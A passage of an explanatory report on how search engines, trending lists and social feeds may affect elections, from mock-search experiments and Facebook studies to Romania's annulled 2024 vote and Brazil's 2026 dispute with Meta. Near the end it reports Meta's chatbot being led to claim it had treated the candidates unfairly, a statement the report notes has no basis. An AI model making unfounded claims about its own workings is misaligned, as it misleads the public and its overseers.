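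### From a mock search engine to an election

Most participants in these experiments knew little about the candidates. The San Diego group rated their familiarity with Gillard and Abbott at 1.4 out of 10, so a few web pages could supply almost everything they knew. In the larger American experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little and 19.3% among those who knew more. Indian participants knew their candidates well, which may be one reason the effect there was much smaller.

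The experiments also lasted only one sitting, in which participants searched for an average of about five to eleven minutes and then immediately said how they would vote. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might fade, but argue that months of biased results would strengthen it. Epstein, Newland and Tang, in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, support this with three experiments on 1,488 undecided American voters, in which repeated exposure to similarly biased material produced larger shifts. But Wang (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, found that most attitude change came with the first of three searches. Neither study followed people through a campaign, so it is unclear how much of an early shift would survive until election day.

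Participants in the mock searches could not follow links out of the pages they read, and in the British experiment they could not change the search query either. A real voter who gets ten flattering pages about one candidate can search for the other, and also gets information from advertising, news and friends.

Perhaps most importantly, the experimental rankings were extreme. In the British experiment, all 15 pages favouring one candidate came before any page favouring the other. If real results lean only slightly, their effect should be smaller, but the original experiments do not show how much smaller.

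### Did Google shift millions of votes?

The 2015 paper includes a formula for the largest winning margin that biased results could overturn in a two-candidate race:

**margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × VMP**

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the vote manipulation power (VMP) is 25%, the formula gives a gap between the two candidates of 2% of all votes. This assumes the undecided voters start evenly split. A 25% gain then raises one candidate's share of them from 50% to 62.5% and leaves the other with 37.5%. That 25-point gap among 8% of the electorate equals 2% of all votes. With the Indian VMP of 10.6%, the formula gives about 0.8%.

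Such a shift could decide a close race. The formula estimates the shift a company could cause if every undecided voter online searched for the candidates, got results as biased as those in the experiment and still felt the effect when voting. It doesn't show that any company has caused one.

In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (2016), Epstein wrote that Google had already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper had said only that nearly 25% of national elections have margins under 3%, and that biased rankings could conceivably affect many of them. A small bias could change the winner of a close election, but a close result is not evidence that the rankings were biased.

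Robert Epstein told the Senate in 2023 that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016, and that it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. Americans cast about 155 million votes in 2024. If 10% of those voters had been undecided, as in his paper's example, Google could have shifted at most 15.5 million votes even by persuading all of them, well short of his upper estimate.

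President Trump repeated a version of the 2016 claim in August 2019. Google called it inaccurate and said it had never re-ranked or altered search results to manipulate political sentiment. Clinton objected that the study behind it covered only 21 undecided voters.

Epstein's team has since monitored much larger groups, recording what appeared on the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022 and of more than 13,000 across the country by December 2023. Epstein argues that researchers must record real voters' screens because Google personalizes its results, and he reports extreme political bias in what the voters saw.

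The larger panels resolve the objection about sample size and are a sensible way to find out what Google shows people, but they do not measure votes. To estimate how many votes biased results shift, Epstein still has to assume that voters react as people did in his experiments. A finding of bias would also need a baseline, because one candidate may simply have had better press. It would not establish intent either, as the 2015 paper acknowledges.

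### What real search results contain

Robertson, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later led one of the best studies of what Google shows real users. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), he and his colleagues used a browser extension to save volunteers' search results around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. They also recorded the results people clicked and the other websites they visited. The final version, published in Nature in 2023, covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

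The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the 2022 version's figures for the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| Partisan gap in news sources | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All their web browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

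Google showed the two partisan groups similar sources, and their own choices widened the difference. In 2020, the gap in what Google showed them was similar to the gap between the Washington Post and the New York Times. Even the small gaps in exposure were largely explained by differences in what people searched for and in characteristics such as age. This is strong evidence against Google trapping partisans in separate filter bubbles.

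The study is weaker evidence against Epstein's claim, because comparing partisans can't reveal a bias that Google applied to everyone. The scores also describe a site's audience, so they don't show whether a particular article was favorable to a candidate. Quartz reported the researchers' warning that their findings do not fully vindicate Google, since some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news there.

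Other audits offer mixed evidence of an overall tilt. *Novelty in News Search* cites some evidence of a modest left-wing lean in Google's results. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) describes a "mainstreaming effect", in which differently slanted queries return very similar results. It also cites a study of searches for candidates in 2016, which found official sources such as campaign websites clustered near the top. Someone who searches for each candidate by name may therefore see each side's own case first.

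The most recent large audit found a lean in the other direction. For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues used automated browsers to send neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo before the 2024 European and American elections. In the five European countries tested, the results mentioned radical-right parties and politicians disproportionately often. For Google, the researchers compared the mentions with polls, past election results and news coverage, none of which fully explained the excess.

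In the United States, all four search engines mentioned the two parties about equally. But when the researchers asked about the most important election issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% with the economy excluded. The other three search engines were more balanced.

These figures measure attention rather than support. An article about a scandal in a far-right party counts as a mention of that party, and an article about immigration may criticize the Republican position. Extra attention might still help a party by making its issues seem more important, but the audit did not test this.

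Research that connects search results with votes has so far found only correlations. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, 2025) found that the way candidates appeared in text and image searches before Switzerland's 2023 election predicted how well they did. But stronger candidates attract more and better coverage, so the search results may have reflected their popularity instead of adding to it.

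### How a topic trends

A trending list usually shows the topics that are rising fastest, not those with the most posts. According to *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023), Twitter said it looked for "organic volume increases above the norm" and also considered the diversity of the posts and of the people writing them. Twitter never disclosed the exact formula.

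Suppose a football hashtag usually gets 50,000 posts an hour and now gets 55,000, while a hashtag about Ana's polling station usually gets 10 and now gets 600. The football hashtag still has over 90 times as many posts, but its rate is only 1.1 times its usual level, while the rate for Ana's is 60 times its usual level. A system that ranks hashtags by how sharply they surge would put Ana's higher. For the same reason, a candidate whom people discuss heavily every day may never trend, and supporters can easily mistake this for censorship.

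Platforms can interfere with trending lists by ignoring suspected spam when counting posts, removing a topic that has qualified, or excluding particular accounts, as Twitter did with the "Trends Blacklist" tag shown in the Twitter Files. Twitter also sold places at the top of the list to advertisers.

Facebook's Trending feature, which ran from 2014 to 2018, at first used human editors. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported a former team member's claim that colleagues had kept stories of interest to conservatives off the list. Facebook said its investigation found no systematic bias and almost identical approval rates for liberal and conservative topics, but could not rule out isolated misconduct. That August, it dismissed the editors, who had served as a check on false stories, and relied more heavily on software. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn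 Kelly.

In China, the state intervenes directly in trending lists. In January 2018, regulators ordered the social network Weibo to suspend its hot-search list for a week, and Weibo brought it back with a section for officially approved themes. Regulators ordered another week's suspension in June 2020. Such orders give Weibo a strong reason to remove sensitive topics before officials complain, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the government ordered a removal or Weibo made it out of caution.

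### Fake trends in Turkey

Outsiders can also exploit how trending lists work. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes a large operation, discovered in Turkey, that made topics trend with posts that almost nobody saw. The attackers controlled thousands of accounts, including some taken over from real users. These accounts posted the chosen phrase at about the same time, surrounded by random words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and deleted the posts within minutes.

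Twitter's system counted the posts without checking whether they still existed. In 71% of the cases the researchers could time, the attackers had deleted all their posts before the phrase reached the trending list. Anyone who clicked on the phrase found no trace of the attack, and the first visible posts could come from the attackers' clients. The deletions also made the owners of the hijacked accounts less likely to notice the attack.

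To see the operation from inside, the researchers signed up an account for a free-followers scheme that the attackers advertised. The account posted 563 times in six months as part of the attacks. The researchers then searched a 1% sample of all tweets for the same pattern and found 19,485 fake trending phrases and about 108,000 participating accounts between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, the attacks accounted for an average of 47.5% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five each day, and 19.7% of those that reached the worldwide top ten.

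Many of the phrases were advertisements, but others were political. The share of Turkey's top five trends that were fake peaked at 68.4% four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election in June 2019. One fake trend was a slogan for Ekrem İmamoğlu, who won that election, and another demanded that Syrians leave Turkey. Real users then took up both. The researchers reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020, but the attacks were still happening in February 2021.

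### What a place on the list adds

Topics usually trend because something has happened, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trending list from the effect of the news. Schlessinger and colleagues avoided this problem by studying manufactured trends. They used 418 of the fake Turkish trends and 75 hashtags that India's governing party, the BJP, had promoted before the 2019 election. The BJP had given volunteers tweets to copy and paste at an agreed time. The researchers excluded the organizers' own posts and looked for new posts from people who did not follow anyone already using the hashtag, and so had probably found it on the trending list.

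Reaching the trending list increased new posts by 60% to 130%, but this amounted to only about one extra post a minute, and the effect faded quickly. The list also helped the Indian campaigns reach new audiences. When people who had probably found a hashtag on the list posted it, about 40% of their followers were seeing it for the first time, compared with about 20% when the people posting had picked it up from accounts they followed.

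The method probably misses some of the effect because it assumes that people saw every hashtag posted by anyone they followed. One of the researchers was a paid consultant to Twitter while the team revised the paper. The study's main limitation is that it counted only people who posted. Many more may have read a slogan on the list without posting, and the study could not measure whether the slogan changed their opinion of a candidate or how they voted.

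## Can platform changes alter turnout or vote choice?

Few studies have measured voting itself. The best evidence on turnout comes from a message Facebook showed on election day in 2010, which slightly increased the number of people who voted. Evidence on vote choice is weaker, but two studies estimate effects that could matter in a close race.

### A message to 61 million people

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds. It urged them to vote, linked to a page for finding polling places and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 613,000 randomly chosen people who got no message and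 another 611,000 who got the message without the pictures.

People sometimes say they voted when they didn't, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. The message with pictures of friends raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.06 to 0.72, calculated from the published standard error). The message without pictures had an estimated effect of zero, so the pictures apparently caused the increase.

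The message also affected people whose friends received it. For each close friend who got the message with pictures, a person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points. Bond and colleagues counted a friendship as close if it was in the top fifth for interaction on Facebook, which gave the average user about ten close friends. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on a person's turnout.

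Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect of each close friend who got the message | 0.224 points | 0.10 points |
| Extra votes from the direct effect | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
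| **Total extra votes** | **340,000** | **270,000** |

A small percentage effect added many voters in 2010 because Facebook reached so many people. An effect of 0.39% among the 6.3 million matched users is about 25,000 voters. The researchers had records for only about 40% of registered voters, so they divided by 0.4 to get roughly 60,000. This estimate assumes that the message had no effect on users they could not match. If it had worked equally well on all 60 million recipients, the direct effect would have been about 234,000 votes. Even the total of 340,000 votes was only 0.14% of the voting-age population.

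These totals are much less certain than they look. The interval for the direct effect in 2010 corresponds to about 9,000 to 110,000 votes. Most of the total also depends on the effect through friends, which is harder to estimate. To test that effect, Bond and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the records of who had received the message. In 95% of the shuffles, chance produced an effect between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The observed effect of 0.224 was not far outside that range.

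The 2012 result modestly supports the earlier finding. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to the full treatment and 73.91% among those assigned to none of it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The difference became statistically significant, at 0.24 points, only after Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, which is a reasonable way to reduce noise. There were good reasons to expect a smaller effect in 2012, because presidential campaigns already urge almost everyone to vote and the analysis included people who never opened Facebook on Election Day. But the two research teams overlapped, and both included Facebook employees, so this was not an independent replication.

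### Sending the message to one side

Neither study measured whom the extra voters chose. Facebook sent the message to nearly everyone, so there is no obvious reason to think it helped one party much more than the other. In the New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, Zittrain (2014) asked what would happen if Facebook showed such a message only to people likely to support its preferred candidate. He called this kind of selective treatment "digital gerrymandering".

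Suppose a state has 500,000 Facebook users who favour Candidate A and 500,000 who favour Candidate B. If everyone gets the message and turnout rises by 0.39 points, each candidate gains 1,950 votes and the gap doesn't change. If only A's supporters get it, A gains 1,950 votes and B gains none. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Facebook would have to guess people's politics, but its guesses wouldn't need to be very accurate. If it guessed wrong for a fifth of users on each side, A would still have a net gain of 1,170 votes.

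Zittrain argued that such a scheme would be hard to notice, because the people with most reason to complain would never see the message. Everyone's feed is different, so there is no standard version to compare with. He opposed a new law against the practice, partly on free-speech grounds. Instead, he wanted companies to become "information fiduciaries", which would promise, among other things, not to personalize content to serve their own ideological goals.

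His scenario was hypothetical, and he gave no example of a platform doing this. But platforms have continued to show voting reminders. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, a study of targeted messages, includes screenshots of reminders on Facebook, Instagram, Google and Twitter from 2020 to 2022. It also has two screenshots of Google's home page from the same day in October 2020, one with a reminder and one without, but they can't show whether politics had anything to do with the difference.

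### Paying people to leave Facebook

The Meta project that tested chronological feeds in 2020 also tested a much larger change, paying people to stay off Facebook or Instagram. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. Researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Over the remaining five weeks, the share of people using the platform on a given day was about 83% lower in the group offered $150.

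Leaving either platform had no significant effect on turnout. The results rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. That limit is four times the effect of Facebook's 2010 message, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the message's.

Allcott and colleagues measured vote choice by giving each person a score of 1 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.046. Since switching from Trump to Biden lowers a person's score by 2, this drop is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching. The paper gives the figure as 1.3% of Trump voters, but the calculation only works for 1.3% of all participants. In the sample, Trump's share of the two-party vote fell by 1.16 percentage points. Leaving Instagram had no significant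 effect on vote choice.

The Facebook result for votes had a p-value of 0.015, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the researchers were testing eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If none of the 16 had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The researchers had therefore committed in advance to a stricter measure, the q-value, which estimates the share of false positives among all results at least as strong as the one in question. The q-value for votes was 0.076, above the registered limit of 0.05.

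The finding is therefore suggestive evidence, not proof, that Facebook helped Trump. One reason for doubt is that participants' opinions of Trump barely changed. A change that small would normally go with a fall of about 0.008 in the vote score, less than a third of the estimated fall. But about 20% of the comparison group reported voting differently from how they had said they would, so persuasion was possible. The estimate also stayed below zero under worst-case assumptions about people who dropped out.

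Even if the effect was real, it applies to people willing to leave Facebook for $150, and it doesn't isolate ranking, because participants lost their friends' posts, groups, news and advertisements all at once. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested political ads separately by removing them from some users' feeds for six weeks before the same election. They found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. This may be partly because most presidential ads were aimed at the party's own supporters.

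According to a Cato Institute research brief, the advertising results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. At that upper limit, $1 million of advertising would still yield 30,000 net votes.

### Twitter's spread from a festival

Experiments on individuals miss users' influence on the people around them. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2023) instead studied whole counties using a natural experiment, in which chance events create groups that are almost as comparable as randomly assigned ones.

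Twitter was little known until it promoted itself in March 2007 at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. People who joined during the festival helped spread the platform in their home counties, which still had more Twitter users years later. Counties that send people to such a festival may be unusual in other ways, so the researchers also looked at the counties of people who followed the festival on Twitter and had joined before March 2007. The most useful comparison is between 108 counties where followers joined only in the festival month and 20 where they joined only earlier. Both groups had residents interested in the festival, but only joining during the festival predicted wider use of Twitter later.

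Fujiwara and colleagues estimate that having 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Trump's share of its two-party vote by about 0.2 points in both 2016 and 2020. The standard error for 2016 implies an interval from about 0.05 to 0.37 points. On their estimate, 30% more users would have lowered his 2016 share by 0.63 points and raised his opponent's by the same amount. That 1.26-point shift is larger than his winning margins in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the states that decided the election.

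Several checks support the result. Five other festivals in 2007 predicted neither Twitter use nor votes. The researchers found no significant effect on presidential elections before 2016 or on congressional elections, which people discussed less on Twitter. In survey data, the effect was concentrated among independents and moderates, who should be easiest to persuade.

Adjusting for measured differences between counties, such as age, education and past voting, reduced the link between festival sign-ups and Trump's 2016 vote share by about four fifths, and unmeasured differences might explain some of the rest. The researchers calculate that unmeasured differences would have to be about seven times as important as the measured ones to explain all of it, though an older method puts the figure at only 1.7. The estimate for 2008 was also about half as large as the one for 2016. It was not statistically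 significant, but an effect that size when Twitter had few users would suggest that the counties already differed.

The study can't separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else on Twitter, including Trump's own tweets, or capture national effects such as television coverage of those tweets. Schwarz told the news agency Anadolu, in an interview carried by TRT World, that the most plausible explanation for the result was that Twitter was predominantly liberal in 2016 and 2020. That makes the result a poor guide to X today. The Facebook estimate points the other way, so there is no reason to expect all social media to favour the same side.

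### From exposure to votes

A simple formula shows how large an effect on individuals would have to be to change a result:

**change in vote share = share of voters on the platform × share of those exposed × change in the chance of voting for the candidate**

Suppose 70% of voters use a platform and 60% of those see a feed altered to help Candidate A, so the alteration reaches 42% of voters. In a two-candidate race where turnout stays the same, each percentage point A gains shifts the gap between the candidates by two points. The table compares the results with a narrow win for B (0.3 points) and a wide one (4 points).

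| Change in exposed voters' chance of choosing A | Change in A's vote share | Change in the gap | B's 0.3-point lead | B's 4-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | Survives | Survives |
| 0.5 points | 0.21 points | 0.42 points | Overturned | Survives |
| 2 points | 0.84 points | 1.68 points | Overturned | Survives |
| 5 points | 2.1 points | 4.2 points | Overturned | Overturned |

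To overturn the narrow result, the alteration would have to switch about 0.36% of exposed voters (one in 280) from B to A, compared with almost 4.8% (one in 21) for the wide result. If it only increased turnout among A's supporters, it would have to add about twice as many votes for A, because none of them would be taken from B.

The last input in the formula, the effect on votes, is by far the least known. Surveys can estimate how many voters use a platform, and the company can count from its logs how many saw the altered feed. But Allcott and colleagues' interval for the effect of leaving Facebook altogether runs from the equivalent of 0.25% of people switching candidates to 2.3%, a ninefold range. A change in ranking would probably do less than leaving, and nobody has measured its effect on votes precisely enough to use in the formula. The experiments on X found changes in opinions, and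 those with mock search engines found changes in what people said they would do, but neither gives the effect on votes.

A survey experiment of ordinary size is also too small to reliably detect an effect that could decide a close election. With 10,000 people in each group and an evenly divided electorate, the margin of error on the difference in vote choice is about 1.4 points, nearly four times the 0.36 points that would overturn the narrow result. Researchers would most likely find no significant effect, even if the same change could decide the election.

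Researchers would need roughly 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.36-point change. Meta sent 10.6 million invitations to recruit the 19,857 Facebook users in the deactivation experiment. At that rate, recruiting 600,000 people would take about 320 million invitations, close to the population of the United States. Researchers could use a much smaller sample if they asked people in advance how they planned to vote. If the answers explained 80% of the variation in final choices, about 60,000 people per group would be enough, but the total of 120,000 would still be six times the size of the Facebook experiment.

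Bond and colleagues used public turnout records to detect a 0.39-point effect on turnout, but no such records exist for vote choice. To measure effects on vote choice, a platform could alter feeds in randomly chosen districts and compare the official results, but it would then be experimenting on the election itself.

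## What happened in Romania in 2024 and Brazil in 2026?

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a scheme to exploit TikTok for one candidate. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates in a presidential run-off equally, and later fined the company for not fully complying. Neither court established how many views the disputed conduct added or removed, or how many votes it changed.

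### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who opposed military aid to Ukraine, was below 10% in most polls before the first round on 24 November 2024. He came first with 2.12 million votes (22.9%), having declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, by 2,740 votes to reach the run-off against Georgescu.

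On 28 November Romania's Supreme Council of National Defence said that one candidate had gained massive exposure because TikTok gave him preferential treatment. It complained that TikTok had not marked him as a candidate and so had not applied the labelling rules for election material to his videos. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount the same day and validated the first round on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

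In the declassified reports, the Romanian Intelligence Service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Almost 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until 11 November. Citing figures from TikTok, the service also reported that one user had paid $381,000 in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu. Those payments are hard to reconcile with a campaign that cost nothing, even if Georgescu did not arrange them.

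The interior ministry described paid posts by more than 100 influencers, who listed the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. Commenters then named Georgescu. The ministry compared this with a Russian campaign in Ukraine, but the investigative site Snoop reported later in December that tax inspectors had traced the money to Romania's National Liberal Party. The party had its own candidate and denied meaning to help Georgescu. Someone may have hijacked its campaign by filling the comments with his name. The foreign intelligence service described Romania as a target of Russian "hybrid" attacks, but the published reports contained no direct evidence that Russia ran the TikTok campaign.

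In its unanimous Decision No. 32, the court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and abused the algorithms of social media platforms. The judges held that this had denied the other candidates an equal chance, and that the first candidate's declaration of zero spending conflicted with the declassified reports. They were judging whether the contest had been fair, so they did not estimate how many voters had changed their minds.

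TikTok denied treating Georgescu differently from other candidates. It had at first disclosed only small networks of fake accounts aimed at Romanian voters, but later in December it reported removing a network of about 27,000 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. TikTok's report is good evidence that a large network existed, but it doesn't show how many real people saw more of Georgescu because of the network.

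### How much visibility did the scheme add?

The effects of fake accounts, paid influencers and the recommender are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. Bought likes and comments make a video look popular, the recommender shows it to more people, and real viewers add their own likes.

Suppose a video about Georgescu has a million views, 20,000 of them from fake accounts and 980,000 from real people. If TikTok would have recommended the video to 900,000 people without the fake activity, the scheme gained him 80,000 real views. If TikTok would have recommended it to only 50,000, the scheme gained him 930,000. The public view count is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, TikTok would have to remove the fake activity from its records and estimate what its system would then have recommended.

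In February 2025, VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed the TikTok campaign in Romania. It described coordinated comments that repeated the same keywords and hashtags, and influencers who may not have known whom they were helping. Measuring the effect of these methods would require TikTok's logs.

Global Witness, which also ran one of the German tests, set up new, politically neutral TikTok accounts before Romania repeated the election in 2025. TikTok recommended much more far-right content to them than other political content. The test can't show what TikTok recommended in November 2024, and the imbalance may simply be because far-right supporters posted more, as they apparently did in Germany.

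The scheme could have put Georgescu in the run-off only by winning him many votes. Without it, he would have finished third only if it had won him at least 233,000 votes, assuming those voters would otherwise have split evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, or about 351,000, assuming they would have chosen neither. Those totals are 11% and 17% of his votes, or 2.5% and 3.8% of all valid votes.

By comparison, Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook had an effect equivalent to 1.3% of people switching candidates. But Georgescu was little known, and in the mock search experiments people who knew little about the candidates were easier to influence, so an effect of this size is possible. A far smaller effect could have decided who faced him, since Lasconi led Ciolacu by only 0.03% of the vote.

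### Criticism of the annulment, and the rerun

Lasconi, who lost her chance to win the run-off, called the annulment illegal. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in February 2025 that Romania had acted on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, gave more detailed guidance in January 2025. Without judging the Romanian decision, it advised courts to annul elections only in exceptional cases and to state precisely which violations they found and on what evidence. It also warned against relying on classified intelligence alone, because candidates and voters cannot check it.

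By that standard the Romanian ruling was thinly reasoned. The judges reversed their validation of the first round after four days and did not estimate how much the scheme had raised Georgescu's visibility. In their defence, the run-off was two days away, and removing an elected president later would have been much harder than stopping the vote. Undeclared spending can also justify action against a campaign even if its effect can't be measured.

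Romania's electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun in March 2025, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. By then the European Commission had opened proceedings against TikTok over the election. George Simion, the leader of AUR, won 41% of the vote in the new first round on 4 May. He lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

Georgescu and Simion together had won 36.8% in November 2024, so the nationalist vote held up after the scheme became public and Georgescu left the race. This suggests that Georgescu met a real demand, but it doesn't show that his voters would have found him without the scheme or chosen him over Simion.

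### Brazil's run-off

In Brazil, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, complained of lost visibility. His opponent was Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October | Bolsonaro leads the first round by 47% to 45% |
| 10 October | The electoral court gives Meta 48 hours to explain alleged restrictions on Lula's posts |
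| 15 October | The court orders Meta to treat the candidates equally |
| 16 October | Folha de S.Paulo reports on Meta's internal messages, and Meta denies bias |
| 20 October | Meta says that it has complied |
| 25 October | Lula wins the run-off |
| 27 October | A Supreme Court judge orders a Federal Police inquiry |
| 10 November | The electoral court fines Meta R$7.5 million |

Richter (2026) reported in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*, for the public news agency Agência Brasil, that the first complaint by Lula's campaign cited five episodes, including a block on paying to promote posts on Instagram and an interruption in view counts. The campaign also said that 255 fake profiles made with AI had drawn about 58 million views and generated attacks on Lula and his wife.

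Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze asked Meta whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in particular places. He pointed out that only Meta controlled the systems that would have done this.

Five days later, Bellizze barred Meta from reducing the distribution of political content, restricting searches or removing posts in ways that created an imbalance between the candidates. Meta's AI tool also had to apply the same criteria to both candidates. The penalty for disobeying was R$500,000 a day, according to *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta* (Savarese, 2026), an Associated Press report. *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta* (Morales, 2026) reported that a majority of the court backed the order on 16 October.

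The campaign had also asked for Meta to double Lula's reach to make up for the views he had lost. Doubling it would restore his normal reach only if he had lost half of it, and nobody outside Meta could tell how much he had lost.

### What Meta admitted and what it left unexplained

Meta said from the start that technical problems had reduced the reach of posts linked to Lula's campaign, according to Pordeus León's *Meta alega problemas técnicos para menor alcance de Lula nas redes* (2026). In a longer statement quoted in ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026), the company blamed global faults, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations, and denied distributing content according to political ideology.

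*Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that Lula's campaign said Bolsonaro's videos were getting 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. Meta later said that a fault had frozen the view counts on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, while people continued to see the videos as normal. If so, Lula's displayed counts were too low, but he didn't lose viewers.

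Even without the fault, that comparison is weak evidence of suppression, for the reasons Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated on TikTok. Paid promotion could also account for some of the gap. *Brazil Shows Platform Illiberalism is Big Tech's New Normal* (Iglesias Keller, Gorwa and Magalhães, 2026) notes that Bolsonaro's campaign spent three times as much on Meta's platforms as Lula's.

The evidence of harm is stronger for paid promotion because it comes from inside Meta. Employees acknowledged in internal messages that restrictions had hurt Lula's Instagram accounts, according to Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula’s accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026). The campaign had been unable to pay to promote certain posts, but Meta's engineers blamed system failures and automated errors. The messages therefore support the claim that Lula lost reach, but they are also some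 evidence against a deliberate plan, at least among those engineers.

According to *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (Morales, 2026), Meta admitted that one of its advertising tools had failed for a day and that advertising had shut down for an hour. It also said that about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders. Court-ordered restrictions are not evidence of the company's bias, but court orders don't account for the other 30% or so, and the figure means little without the equivalent one for Bolsonaro.

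Instagram's search often failed to find President Lula's profile when people typed "Lula". *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) describes internal records in which Meta traced this to a rule that required a match of at least five characters to find a candidate's account. "Lula" has four letters, "Flávio" six and "Bolsonaro" nine, so a politically neutral rule could have hidden Lula's profile but not Flávio Bolsonaro's.

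Employees told Folha that Meta had fixed the fault, but another employee reported it again on 20 October. CTRL+Z, the campaign group that Dias directs, ran its own searches and found that searching for "Lula" still did not bring up his profile, while searching for Bolsonaro's name worked. Meta told the news site Tecmundo that it does not recommend candidates' accounts in search, to comply with electoral rules. That policy could explain why a candidate is missing from suggestions, but not why searching by name worked for Bolsonaro and not for Lula.

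**Recommendations.** Brazil's electoral court forbids platforms from recommending candidates' accounts, yet Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels were recommended. ABC News noted that Meta's statement did not explain this. *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (2026), published by the left-leaning outlet Brasil de Fato, reported that Meta also acknowledged in the internal messages that searches had improperly suggested Bolsonaro's profile. These recommendations are the largest gap in Meta's explanation, because a worldwide fault in view counts or advertising tools could not have caused them.

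**AI images.** Meta AI refused to make campaign images of Lula but made them of Flávio Bolsonaro when users typed "Flávio" and "22", his party's ballot number. Meta said its block on images of candidates had missed generic first names combined with ballot numbers, so users could make images of Bolsonaro for a day longer than images of Lula. The explanation is plausible, since "Flávio" is a common name and "Lula" almost always means the president. Dias says the tool continued to make images of Bolsonaro with little prompting after Meta announced further measures.

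A columnist also got the chatbot to say that it had treated the candidates unfairly. This is not evidence that it did, because a chatbot can produce such a statement without any information about how its filters work.

CTRL+Z also collected more than 1,100 user reports of bans, blocked features or sudden drops in reach, over 90% of them from Lula's supporters. Like the complaints Human Rights Watch gathered, these reports can't measure bias, because Lula's supporters had the most reason to respond.

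### Were the faults one-sided?

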